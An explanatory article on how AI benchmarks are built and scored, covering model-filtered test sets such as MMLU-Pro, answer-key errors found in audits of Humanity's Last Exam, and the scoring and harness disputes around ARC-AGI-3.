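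MMLU-Pro separated the best models much better than MMLU did. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 9 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 1 point on MMLU. The filter may explain little of this difference, because the extra options and new questions also made the test harder. The panel was also far weaker than the models that people wanted to compare. GPT-4o scored 72.6% when the test came out, so MMLU-Pro was never very hard for the best models, even though it was hard for the small ones on its panel.

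BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and its harder version, BigCodeBench-Hard, has 148. According to Li, one condition for keeping a task was that fewer than half of a panel of models had solved it.

Two benchmarks show how much such rules vary in strictness. *ARCH-B* (2026), an image-understanding test, started with 2,200 automatically generated questions. Its makers then manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two of four leading models had answered correctly. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark that also uses images, started with 68,214 questions. Its makers removed duplicates, then every question that any of four models solved, which left 3,466, or 5%.

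### The first systematic test

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) were the first to test systematically how the choice of filter model affects results. They adapted AFLite to filter only test items, ran it on four datasets using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, and scored all 18 on every filtered version.

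Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and filtering with a stronger model generally made them even harder. On MNLI, another inference dataset, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After the strongest model filtered the set, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

The models' ranking depended on which model was used to filter the items. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the filter used the same underlying model. Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the other changes in ranking. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or the items may have become so hard that all the models were close to guessing and small amounts of luck decided the order. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the change on the two inference datasets, because scores there were very close together after strong filtering.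 On the two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed well above guessing, better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

The filter also kept too many items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each inference item, and the stronger the filter model, the less the labellers agreed about the items that remained. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) gives an example of such an item: does "Ed ate a burrito" imply that Ed ate a sandwich? Most American English speakers would say no, but some officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

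A filter that keeps the questions a model fails also collects questions whose answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a pool are wrong, and that a model solves 90% of the sound items and none of the faulty ones. The model fails 9.5% of the pool through its own mistakes and another 5% because of the answer key. If the test maker keeps only these failures, about a third of the new test is faulty. Expert review is therefore very important in MMLU-Pro. Among the questions taken from MMLU, the experts found 350 wrong answers and 385 questions that were otherwise unsuitable. They reviewed only questions that had survived the filter, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the filter had concentrated the faults.

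Phang and colleagues used one filter model at a time, all small by today's standards. They suggested that using a mixed panel might be fairer to the models in it, but expected it to select just as many disputed items.

### Is a test of failures a benchmark?

Bowman and Dahl argue that finding examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They accept that a filter can remove accidental clues, but it can also cause under-coverage by removing examples that test skills the filter model already has. They also think filtering gives researchers a reason to build models that differ from current ones without being better.

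For example, suppose model A makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 items, and those 100 items become the test. Model B also makes 100 mistakes, but only 20 are on the same items as A's. Model C makes 50 mistakes, 40 of them on the same items as A's. On the full set, A and B score 90% and C scores 95%. On the test, A scores 0%, C scores 60% and B scores 80%. B beats C on the test because it shares fewer mistakes with A, even though C is more accurate on the full set.

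Bowman made a related point about absolute scores in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). Anyone who makes mistakes, even a careful human, will score zero on a test made up of those mistakes, so scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He criticises a paper that used results from a similar kind of test to argue that models had no real understanding of language. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, the slides for a later talk, he explains that such claims are dangerous because technical and policy work on risks such as mass surveillance has to begin long before the risks arrive, which is hard if researchers keep reporting that the technology does not work.

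Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defend the approach in *Dynabench*, which appeared in the same month as Bowman and Dahl's paper and is not a direct reply to it. They introduce an online platform where people try to fool current models, with new models for each round. They point out that models with superhuman scores on ordinary benchmarks still failed simple examples, and argue that in critical systems the worst case matters more than the average. The platform's fourth round of inference items used two models of different designs so that the items would not depend too closely on one model.

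The failures can show which kinds of reasoning models handle worst. To identify these, Williams, Thrush and Kiela sorted the items from Adversarial NLI by the reasoning they require in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020).

Bowman agrees that adversarial collection is promising for analysing and training models, but he objects to using the collected items as a benchmark, and there he has the better argument. A set of confirmed failures proves that a model has weaknesses but not how often they matter, even for someone who cares only about the worst case. The share of attempts that fool a model is more useful because it also counts the attempts that fail. In Adversarial NLI, this share fell from 18% in the first round to 8% in the second. It still depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers are, so it is comparable only between models that faced similar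 attackers.

A model's score on the original pool can sometimes be calculated from its results on a hard test. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, divide items into levels of difficulty. As with kept and dropped items, the overall score is an average weighted by the share of items at each level. If a model gets 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, it scores 84% on a pool that is 80% easy and 51% on a test that is 20% easy. Anyone who knows the model's score at each level and the original mix can calculate the 84%.

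This requires the hard items in the test to be a fair sample of the hard items in the pool. A model filter breaks that condition for the models on its panel, because among equally difficult items it tends to keep the ones those models fail.

### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

Li worked out how this affects a panel member's score. Suppose the panel is models A, B, C and D, and the test maker keeps an item if fewer than half of them (none or one) solve it. We can see the effect of including A by replacing it with an outside model, U.

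| Item | How many of B, C and D solve it | A | U | With A on the panel | With U on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | solves | solves | kept | kept |
| 2 | 0 | fails | fails | kept | kept |
| 3 | 1 | fails | solves | kept | dropped |
| 4 | 1 | solves | fails | dropped | kept |
| 5 | 3 | solves | fails | dropped | dropped |

The last vote decides only items 3 and 4, where exactly one of the other three models succeeds. If A votes, the test keeps the item A fails and drops the one A solves. A then solves one of the three kept items and scores 33%. If U votes instead, A solves two of the three and scores 67%.

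The same happens with any panel, threshold or pool. Compared with U's vote, A's vote can only add items that A fails and remove items that A solves. Let *n* be the number of items kept when A votes, *e* the number kept only when A votes, *l* the number kept only when U votes, and *s* A's score when U votes. The amount that A loses by voting is

(*e* × *s* + *l* × (1 − *s*)) / *n*.

In the example, this is (1 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 3, or 33 points. None of the terms can be negative, so A's own vote can never raise its score. The proof assumes that A is scored on the same answers that were used in the vote. If A answers again, it will probably still be at a disadvantage, but the proof no longer applies.

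### How large the penalty is

To measure the penalty, Li drew random panels of different sizes, using stored results from many models. He compared each member's score when an outside model replaced it with its score when the same outside model replaced another member. The table shows the average loss from voting, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Panel of 8 | Largest panel tested |
|---|---|---|
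| BigCodeBench | 4.07 | 0.39 (96 models) |
| MMLU, with MMLU-Pro's rule | 6.48 | 1.03 (64 models) |

On a test the size of BigCodeBench-Hard, 4.07 points is about six tasks, enough to change the order of two similar models. The penalty shrinks in larger panels because one vote is less likely to be decisive. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench, but it fell more slowly on MMLU.

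Part of the penalty remained when models answered in a different format. BigCodeBench describes each task in two ways, with a detailed specification or with a shorter instruction. When a panel of eight models' answers to the detailed version were used to select tasks, the models lost 4.05 points on those same answers and 1.24 on their answers to the short version, which were not used in the selection. Across panel sizes, the loss on the short version was about a third of the loss on the detailed one. That third is unlikely to be due to luck in a single run. The other two thirds may be due to luck, or to weaknesses that appear only with one kind of prompt. Collecting new answers in the same format would help to separate these two causes.

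The penalty also affected models related to those on the panel. Li compared panels of eight in which four members came from one model line, such as Qwen or Mistral, with panels in which only one did. On items chosen by the panels with four, other models from that line, which had not voted, scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models from lines whose number of seats had not changed. He detected this for six of seven lines. The effect is small, about one task on a test of 148, but a larger panel does not necessarily remove it. In random panels, the effect of a model's own vote shrank as the panel grew, but the part of the penalty that came from other members of its line did not shrink in the same way.

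### Did the panel change MMLU-Pro's rankings?

Using a panel of models to pick the questions probably doesn't skew comparisons between most models that people would want to compare. Li identified 6,580 original MMLU questions that are still in MMLU-Pro and compared models' scores on these with their scores on all of MMLU. The five of the eight panel members with stored results did, on average, 1.68 points worse on the kept questions than models of similar overall ability. One Llama 2 model did 5.36 points worse, while the Yi model on the panel did about a point better.

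Li then looked at 75 models: the five panel members and 70 others not derived from the panel. Of the 2,775 pairs, 261 were in a different order on the kept questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random selections of the same size. But most of these changes involved weak models. The 31 weakest of the 70 scored 24–27% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order there means almost nothing. Among models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range random selections gave for these pairs.

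The results were different when Li added 79 models derived from the panel's members. He found 36 reversals too large to be explained by the sampling of questions. In every one, the model that fell behind was derived from one of the two Llama 2 models, whose line had held half of the panel's votes. This does not prove that the panel caused the reversals, because the published data do not show which questions the filter removed and which the experts removed later.

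BigCodeBench-Hard also reordered 935 of 11,628 pairs of models, but random selections of 148 tasks reorder about as many, and Li could not establish any of the reversals. These results are reassuring about rankings of models unrelated to the panel. They are less reassuring for a new benchmark whose panel consists of the current best models, because people will compare those models and their successors.

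### What a benchmark should disclose

Li recommends that benchmark makers name the models on the panel and their model families, state the rule for picking questions and how it treats ties, and keep each model's result on each item. Anyone who publishes a comparison should report panel members and their relatives separately, and say whether the scored answers are the same ones used to pick the questions. MMLU-Pro's makers named the panel and stated the rule but did not publish the votes.

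The threshold also has to suit the number of answer options. *ProactiveBench* (2026), which tests whether models that read images take the initiative, has to exclude questions that a model can answer immediately. It ran 22 models and dropped any question that at least six of them answered correctly from four options. If all 22 guessed independently, at least six would be right 48% of the time, so the rule could discard almost half of the questions that no model knew. If MMLU-Pro's eight models guessed in the same way, its rule would drop a question less than 3% of the time. *ProactiveBench* also states that its filter will not affect future models because they will all face the same questions. Li's results on related models give reason to doubt this, since the same questions can be harder for one line of models than for another.

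Some benchmark makers check for bias themselves. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, names the five model families used to filter its questions and examines whether they gained an advantage. It attributes the higher scores of two of them, Claude and GPT, to their generally strong safety training. That is plausible, but the paper compared 15 models from the filter families with only three others, so it could easily miss a bias of a few points. And if a filter keeps the questions its models fail, the check should look for a disadvantage to those models instead of an advantage.

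None of this shows how well models do on the questions that a filter removed. *KMMMU* could let others find out easily by also releasing a random sample of the questions it dropped. A sample of 400 would estimate a model's score on all the dropped questions with a margin of error of about 5 points.

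## Humanity's Last Exam: questions kept because models failed them

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tried each question on leading models before submitting it, and human reviewers normally saw only the questions that the models failed. Most of the panel-filtered benchmarks above instead ran models on an existing stock of questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet and quantum mechanics. The organisers wanted it to show how far models were from human experts, and to be the last broad academic exam with fixed answers that anyone would need to write for models.

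### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Almost 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). Each question needed a short answer or a set of options so that software could grade it. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

The submission software tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without an image also went to two more OpenAI models. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass with one correct answer, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 (19%) produced a question that passed.

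Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. These rewards attracted experts, but they also gave contributors a strong reason to write questions the models would fail.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the 13,000 questions. They checked whether each question was precise, original, hard to find online and usually at graduate level, and whether the models had really got it wrong. The organisers estimated that each review would take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five. In a second round, organisers and the best reviewers chose the final questions. They had instructions to reject questions that were artificially difficult, such as long sums that a model could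 not do without a calculator, which guards directly against irrelevant difficulty.

Other instructions made it less clear what the exam measures. Questions below graduate level were acceptable if the models failed them, and some trivia about films and television was also welcome. A question could therefore qualify as "expert-level" partly because models failed it.

After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors and had students solve a sample of the questions in full. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those that were easy to find online. The final set of 2,500 questions dates from April 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

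### Why the filter collects wrong answers

When questions are kept because models failed them, the share with wrong answer keys rises as the models improve, because better models fail fewer of the sound questions. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and that a model fails all 30. If it solves 80% of the 970 sound questions, it fails 194 of them, so 30 of the 224 kept questions (13%) have wrong keys. If it solves 95%, it fails only 48 or 49 sound questions, and about 38% of the kept questions have wrong keys.

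The filter for Humanity's Last Exam kept about 18.6% of attempts. If every faulty question passed, filtering would multiply the faulty share by about 5.4 (1/0.186), so an error rate of 3% among the attempts would become 16% among the questions sent to reviewers. This estimate is rough because contributors could try several versions of one question, and because models sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor and so match a wrong answer key.

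The software that graded the models' answers could cause the same problem by marking a correct answer wrong, which made an easy question look hard. The organisers asked reviewers to check for this. Reviewers could usually do so quickly by comparing the model's answer with the answer key, whereas finding an error in the key often meant solving a research-level problem.

### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reported that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted directly with published research, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* says FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter.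 The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which only five atoms have ever existed. Chemists predict it would be a solid, and published inventories of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentives, because contributors had to write questions that the models failed, while reviewers did not have to check the answers. FutureHouse had an interest in the result because it noticed the errors while testing its own agent, but the arithmetic above supports its explanation.

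The organisers responded in a revised version of their paper. They had audited two samples of 200 questions, using the first to find common types of fault and correct them throughout the exam. On the second, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 5 points either way. A separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions put disagreement at 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues consider the single-reviewer rule closer to FutureHouse's method and argue that it is too strict. In several cases one reviewer found something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper needed to confirm an answer.

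That is a good reason not to call all of FutureHouse's 29% wrong. The organisers also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may be unable to check. This is a weaker defence of the exam, because a model can at best predict a result that nobody has published, so failing such a question is poor evidence that it lacks an expert's knowledge. The organisers' rules also called for each question to have one objectively correct answer, and it is doubtful that a question has one if specialists still disagree after discussing it.

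A later check of physics questions gave a similar figure. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 questions that require several steps of reasoning and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

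### HLE-Verified

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, while several models attempted every question eight times. Internal experts then made the final decision and passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for others, and 1,143 passed after revision. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

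The 73% figure includes questions that may not be wrong. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. "Uncertain" often means the team lacked the expertise or evidence to decide, especially in engineering and the humanities.

The scores allow a better estimate. The paper reports how much the revision raised seven models' scores on the whole text-only exam and on the questions whose text or answer it changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions. If the overall gain came only from the changed questions, they must make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some of the changes only repaired notation, so 26% is probably an upper estimate of the share with serious faults, though it is well above the organisers' 15.4%.

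After the revision, the seven models scored an average of 9 points higher on the whole exam and 34 points higher on the changed questions. The faulty questions had therefore made the models look considerably weaker than they were, but the only change in the ranking was that two models were no longer tied.

The repaired questions were also easier than the rest. On the revised exam, GPT-5.2 solved 52% of them and, by the same arithmetic, about 40% of the others. For Grok 4.1 the figures were 43% and about 24%. The filter would produce this pattern, because an easy question could pass it only if its answer key was wrong.

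Another possible explanation is that the new answer keys agree with models too often, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they repaired questions. Experts made the final decisions, but they may have relied too much on those answers. The team also works for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and any developer benefits from a finding that models are better than their scores suggest. There is no sign that the team favoured its own model, however, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average. Earlier audits by groups with different methods and interests also found many faults, so the direction of the correction is fairly certain even if its size is not.

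Errors in the answer key also cap scores. If 15.4% of the answers are wrong, a model that knows everything would score about 85%. If 26% of the questions are faulty, the limit is nearer 80% than 74%, because the best models got credit for about a fifth of those questions even before the repairs. As on SWE-bench Verified, 100% is not a sensible target. A model that scored well above these limits would probably have learned the answer key, including its errors.

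### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The early 2026 scores, based on the original answer key, come from Zhai and colleagues, who don't mention any use of tools. The later scores are Anthropic's own results, as republished by the software company Vellum.

| Period | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7 | – |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0 | – |
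| Early 2025 | o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4 | – |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 (text-only questions) | 33.4 | – |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (text-only questions) | 40.4 | – |
| By October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| By October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 |
| By October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 |

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Progress without tools seems to have been slightly slower than that.

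Tools added only 4 to 7 points to the scores of the three Claude models. The exam understates how much web search helps models answer expert questions, because the organisers removed questions that search made easy.

Score differences of a few points between evaluators mean little. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that one model gained 6–7 points, mostly in mathematics, when its makers replaced the official answer format with the one it had seen in training. The official format added difficulty irrelevant to what the exam is meant to measure, and its effect on the score was as large as the benefit of tools.

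Refusals can also lower a score. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Claude Fable 5, about 5 points less than Anthropic did, and the model refused 9% of the questions. Some questions about biology and chemistry trigger its safeguards. Artificial Analysis (2026) used a setting that can pass such questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the 53% may include some of that model's answers.

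A model may refuse a question it could answer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while approved organisations can use Mythos. A score that includes refusals may describe what most customers get, but it can understate the underlying model's knowledge.

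In October 2026, after the exam had lasted 21 months, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same organisers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the original as a legacy test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the new set with 68%, but that score isn't comparable with the scores in the table because the questions are different.

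### A starting point near zero

Phan and colleagues took the low first scores as a sign of a significant gap between models and human experts, but acknowledged that the scores were low "partially by design". They also warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The second statement undermines the first. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so someone who guessed on those and got the rest wrong would average at most 4.8%. GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored lower. They could do worse than guessing because the organisers had selected questions that leading models, including three of these four, answered wrongly. At least one model had answered correctly in the 81% of attempts that did not pass this filter.

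The selection also made the models look overconfident. The organisers asked each model how sure it was of its answers and found calibration errors, meaning gaps between confidence and accuracy, of 73 to 89 points. They took this as a sign that models make things up. But if a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, it gets ten wrong, and a filter that keeps only those ten questions makes it look 90% confident and never correct. Errors in the answer key add to the effect by marking confident, correct answers wrong. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. Models may well have been overconfident in early 2025, but these figures cannot show by how much.

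The later rise in scores, from 8% for o1 to 61% for Claude Fable 5.1, is far too large to come mainly from luck or a better answer format. When the organisers tested the panel models again on the finished exam, the models still scored only 3–8%. The questions were also hard for DeepSeek-R1, which was not on the panel. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, compared with 7.8% for o1, a panel model of similar strength.

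Some of the increase could come from models having seen the questions, which are public. The organisers kept a second set private so evaluators can test for this.

Even if the whole increase is real progress, it covers a small part of what contributors tried. The 2,500 released questions equal 3.6% of the logged attempts, so a gain of 53 points on them adds about 2 points to the score on the whole pool. If Fable 5.1 improved equally on all 13,000 questions that the panel failed, the gain would add about 10 points. A full comparison would also need both models' scores on the questions that the panel solved. Those questions might add further points, since o1 itself did not solve all of them.

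The rise in scores is still important. It shows that models began to correctly answer questions they had recently failed, but not that they went from almost no expert knowledge to a lot of it within two years.

### What 61% says about expertise

The results table in the organisers' paper compares models only with each other. A human score would be hard to interpret. A specialist in bird anatomy might know about the hummingbird's tendons but would probably fail the questions on category theory. A model that scores 61% across all subjects therefore probably outscores any one person, but it could still do worse than the relevant specialist in every field. To compare models with experts, evaluators would need to give the questions in each field to people who work in it.

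Scores for separate subjects may add little to a model's overall score. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models on the text-only multiple-choice questions and analyzed the results with the kind of statistical model used in adaptive exams. One general factor dominated the results, and subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a model's chemistry score, for example, should not count as evidence of a distinct ability in chemistry. This pattern may partly reflect differences in overall strength among the 29 models, which can hide smaller differences between subjects. They also found that the questions may not separate the strongest models well.

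The type of question seems to matter more. HLE-Diamond has equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. A single score doesn't show this difference. The reasoning score is probably the better guide for a chemist who wants help with a calculation, and the knowledge score for one who wants an obscure fact.

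Phan and colleagues do not claim that a high score would show that a model can do research. The exam contains only questions with known answers, while researchers also have to choose problems, design experiments and notice when a result is wrong. The rules also excluded questions related to weapons of mass destruction, so the low scores of 2025 and the higher scores of 2026 are not direct evidence about that danger.

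A test maker can remove questions without losing track of the overall score. For CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. Those models scored 100% on the dropped questions, so one that solves 72% of the remaining 40 scores 84% on the full set. Readers cannot do the same calculation for HLE, because they know that the panel of models did well on the discarded questions but not how well each model did.

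## ARC-AGI-3: puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, kept games that untrained people could solve, whereas Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models failed. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By early September, one model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

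### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

According to the organisers' technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games use only ideas that people supposedly share without schooling, for example that objects persist and that some pursue goals. This removes a lot of irrelevant difficulty but also limits what the games cover, because people learn most new skills at work partly through language.

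Anyone can play 25 of the games. The organisers test commercial models on another 55 "semi-private" games and keep the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The organisers learned from their earlier sets of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, that hiding the test puzzles is not enough if the public ones are very similar. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning used the puzzles' code for colours, even though the prompt did not contain it.

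### How easy the games are for people

The organisers tested 414 candidate games on nearly 500 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and it could enter the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it.

This rule does not mention AI, so it does not lower models' first scores through chance, as filtering tasks by model performance does. AI still influenced the design, because the organisers released preview games and used early AI results to check their choices.

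Requiring two of ten testers to solve a game is a low bar if the game is meant to be easy. Even if only one person in ten can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers solved one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 solved another. Across the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the rate was probably lower for the private games, which are harder.

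ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) opened with "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people solved each game, which was a requirement for including it in the test. The 0.26% measures how efficiently models played. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the two figures are not on the same scale. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the scoring used for models.

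### Counting actions

An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes, and it can think for as long as it likes between them. For each completed level,

level score = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI took. If a person needs 10 steps and the AI needs 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that needs 20 steps gets 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero.

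The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. If an AI completes only the first three of six levels and uses twice as many actions as the baseline, it scores 25% on each of those three. Its score for the game is then (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 21, or about 7%, where 21 is the sum of the six weights. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

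At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player's step count. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median for players who completed the level. It had found a level where an early choice, made without enough information, could rule out the shortest solution, so a very tight baseline partly rewarded luck. If the second-best player finished a level in 10 steps, the median player in 14 and an AI in 20, the change would raise the AI's score on that level from 25% to 49%.

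ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so very good play on one level can make up for a small weakness on another. The score for a whole game is still capped at 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The median is still a demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who got stuck earlier. In one public game, only 2 of 12 people reached the end, so the baseline for the last level comes from the slower of those two, who did better than most of the testers.

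momom2, a forum user who criticised the technical report in detail, objects that squaring punishes below-human play for no good reason and that the baseline is noisy. The organisers' case for squaring is that an AI would otherwise get half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person, which would make it harder to tell nearly human play from much weaker play. Both scales rank two AIs on a single level in the same order, so the choice mostly affects how large a gap looks.

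But squaring does not explain why scores were so low at launch. To save money, the organisers stop a run once the AI has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the AI that needs 100 steps in the example above would get zero in an official test. Any level completed within this limit scores at least 4%, so removing the square could multiply a score by at most five. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the technical report's launch table, would have scored at most 2.5% instead of 0.5%. Its score was so low because it failed to complete most levels within the limit.

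### Intelligence as efficient learning

The scoring is based on a definition of intelligence by François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill at any particular task. A chess program can beat every human without being able to learn a simple card game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* applies this definition to games, where it means how efficiently a player turns information from the environment into a working strategy. Each action reveals some information, so a player who needs fewer actions has learned more from each.

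The organisers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Their benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that level, and they make a new version whenever AI closes the gap on the old one.

Learning takes resources other than actions. The run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted. An AI could match people on this benchmark and still cost far more. The organisers do publish each run's cost beside its score.

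The remaining gap is better evidence that something is missing than of how much. If untrained people can learn a game and a model cannot, the model either lacks some ability or cannot use it in the test. But the organisers chose this kind of game because they expected it to show a gap, so the size of the gap depends partly on their choice. A score of 0.26% therefore did not mean that AI was 0.26% of the way to general intelligence. Bowman made a similar argument about tests built from a model's failures.

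In April, ARC Prize presented the human results as proof that AGI had not arrived, but in September it did not take a nearly perfect AI score as proof that AGI had arrived. These positions are consistent if solving the games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. Tests meant to rule out a dangerous capability use the same logic. In both cases, a failure is informative only if the model had a fair chance to show what it can do.

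### The dispute over the harness

Many developers build harnesses that help a model play these games, for example by letting it write programs to search its past moves. The organisers excluded such harnesses from official scores because they wanted to test models that nobody had prepared for ARC-AGI-3. They also worried that scores achieved with a specialised harness would mostly measure the intelligence of its designers. Each model therefore got the same short instructions and no tools.

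An experiment described in the technical report supports their worry. Researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games, and the organisers then tested them on other games. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, so the official setup could give a score of zero on a game the model could solve with help. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness, which shows that the harness did not give it a general ability to learn games.

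In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why the two models still scored below 1%. The models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Breakout, and sometimes won a level without learning from it. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking does, then failed the second level because it stuck to that theory.

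OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

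OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but both settings are standard in its products. The human testers could also remember their plans from one move to the next.

Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he replied that harnesses designed for the benchmark remain off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fine. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if the organisers report settings and costs clearly.

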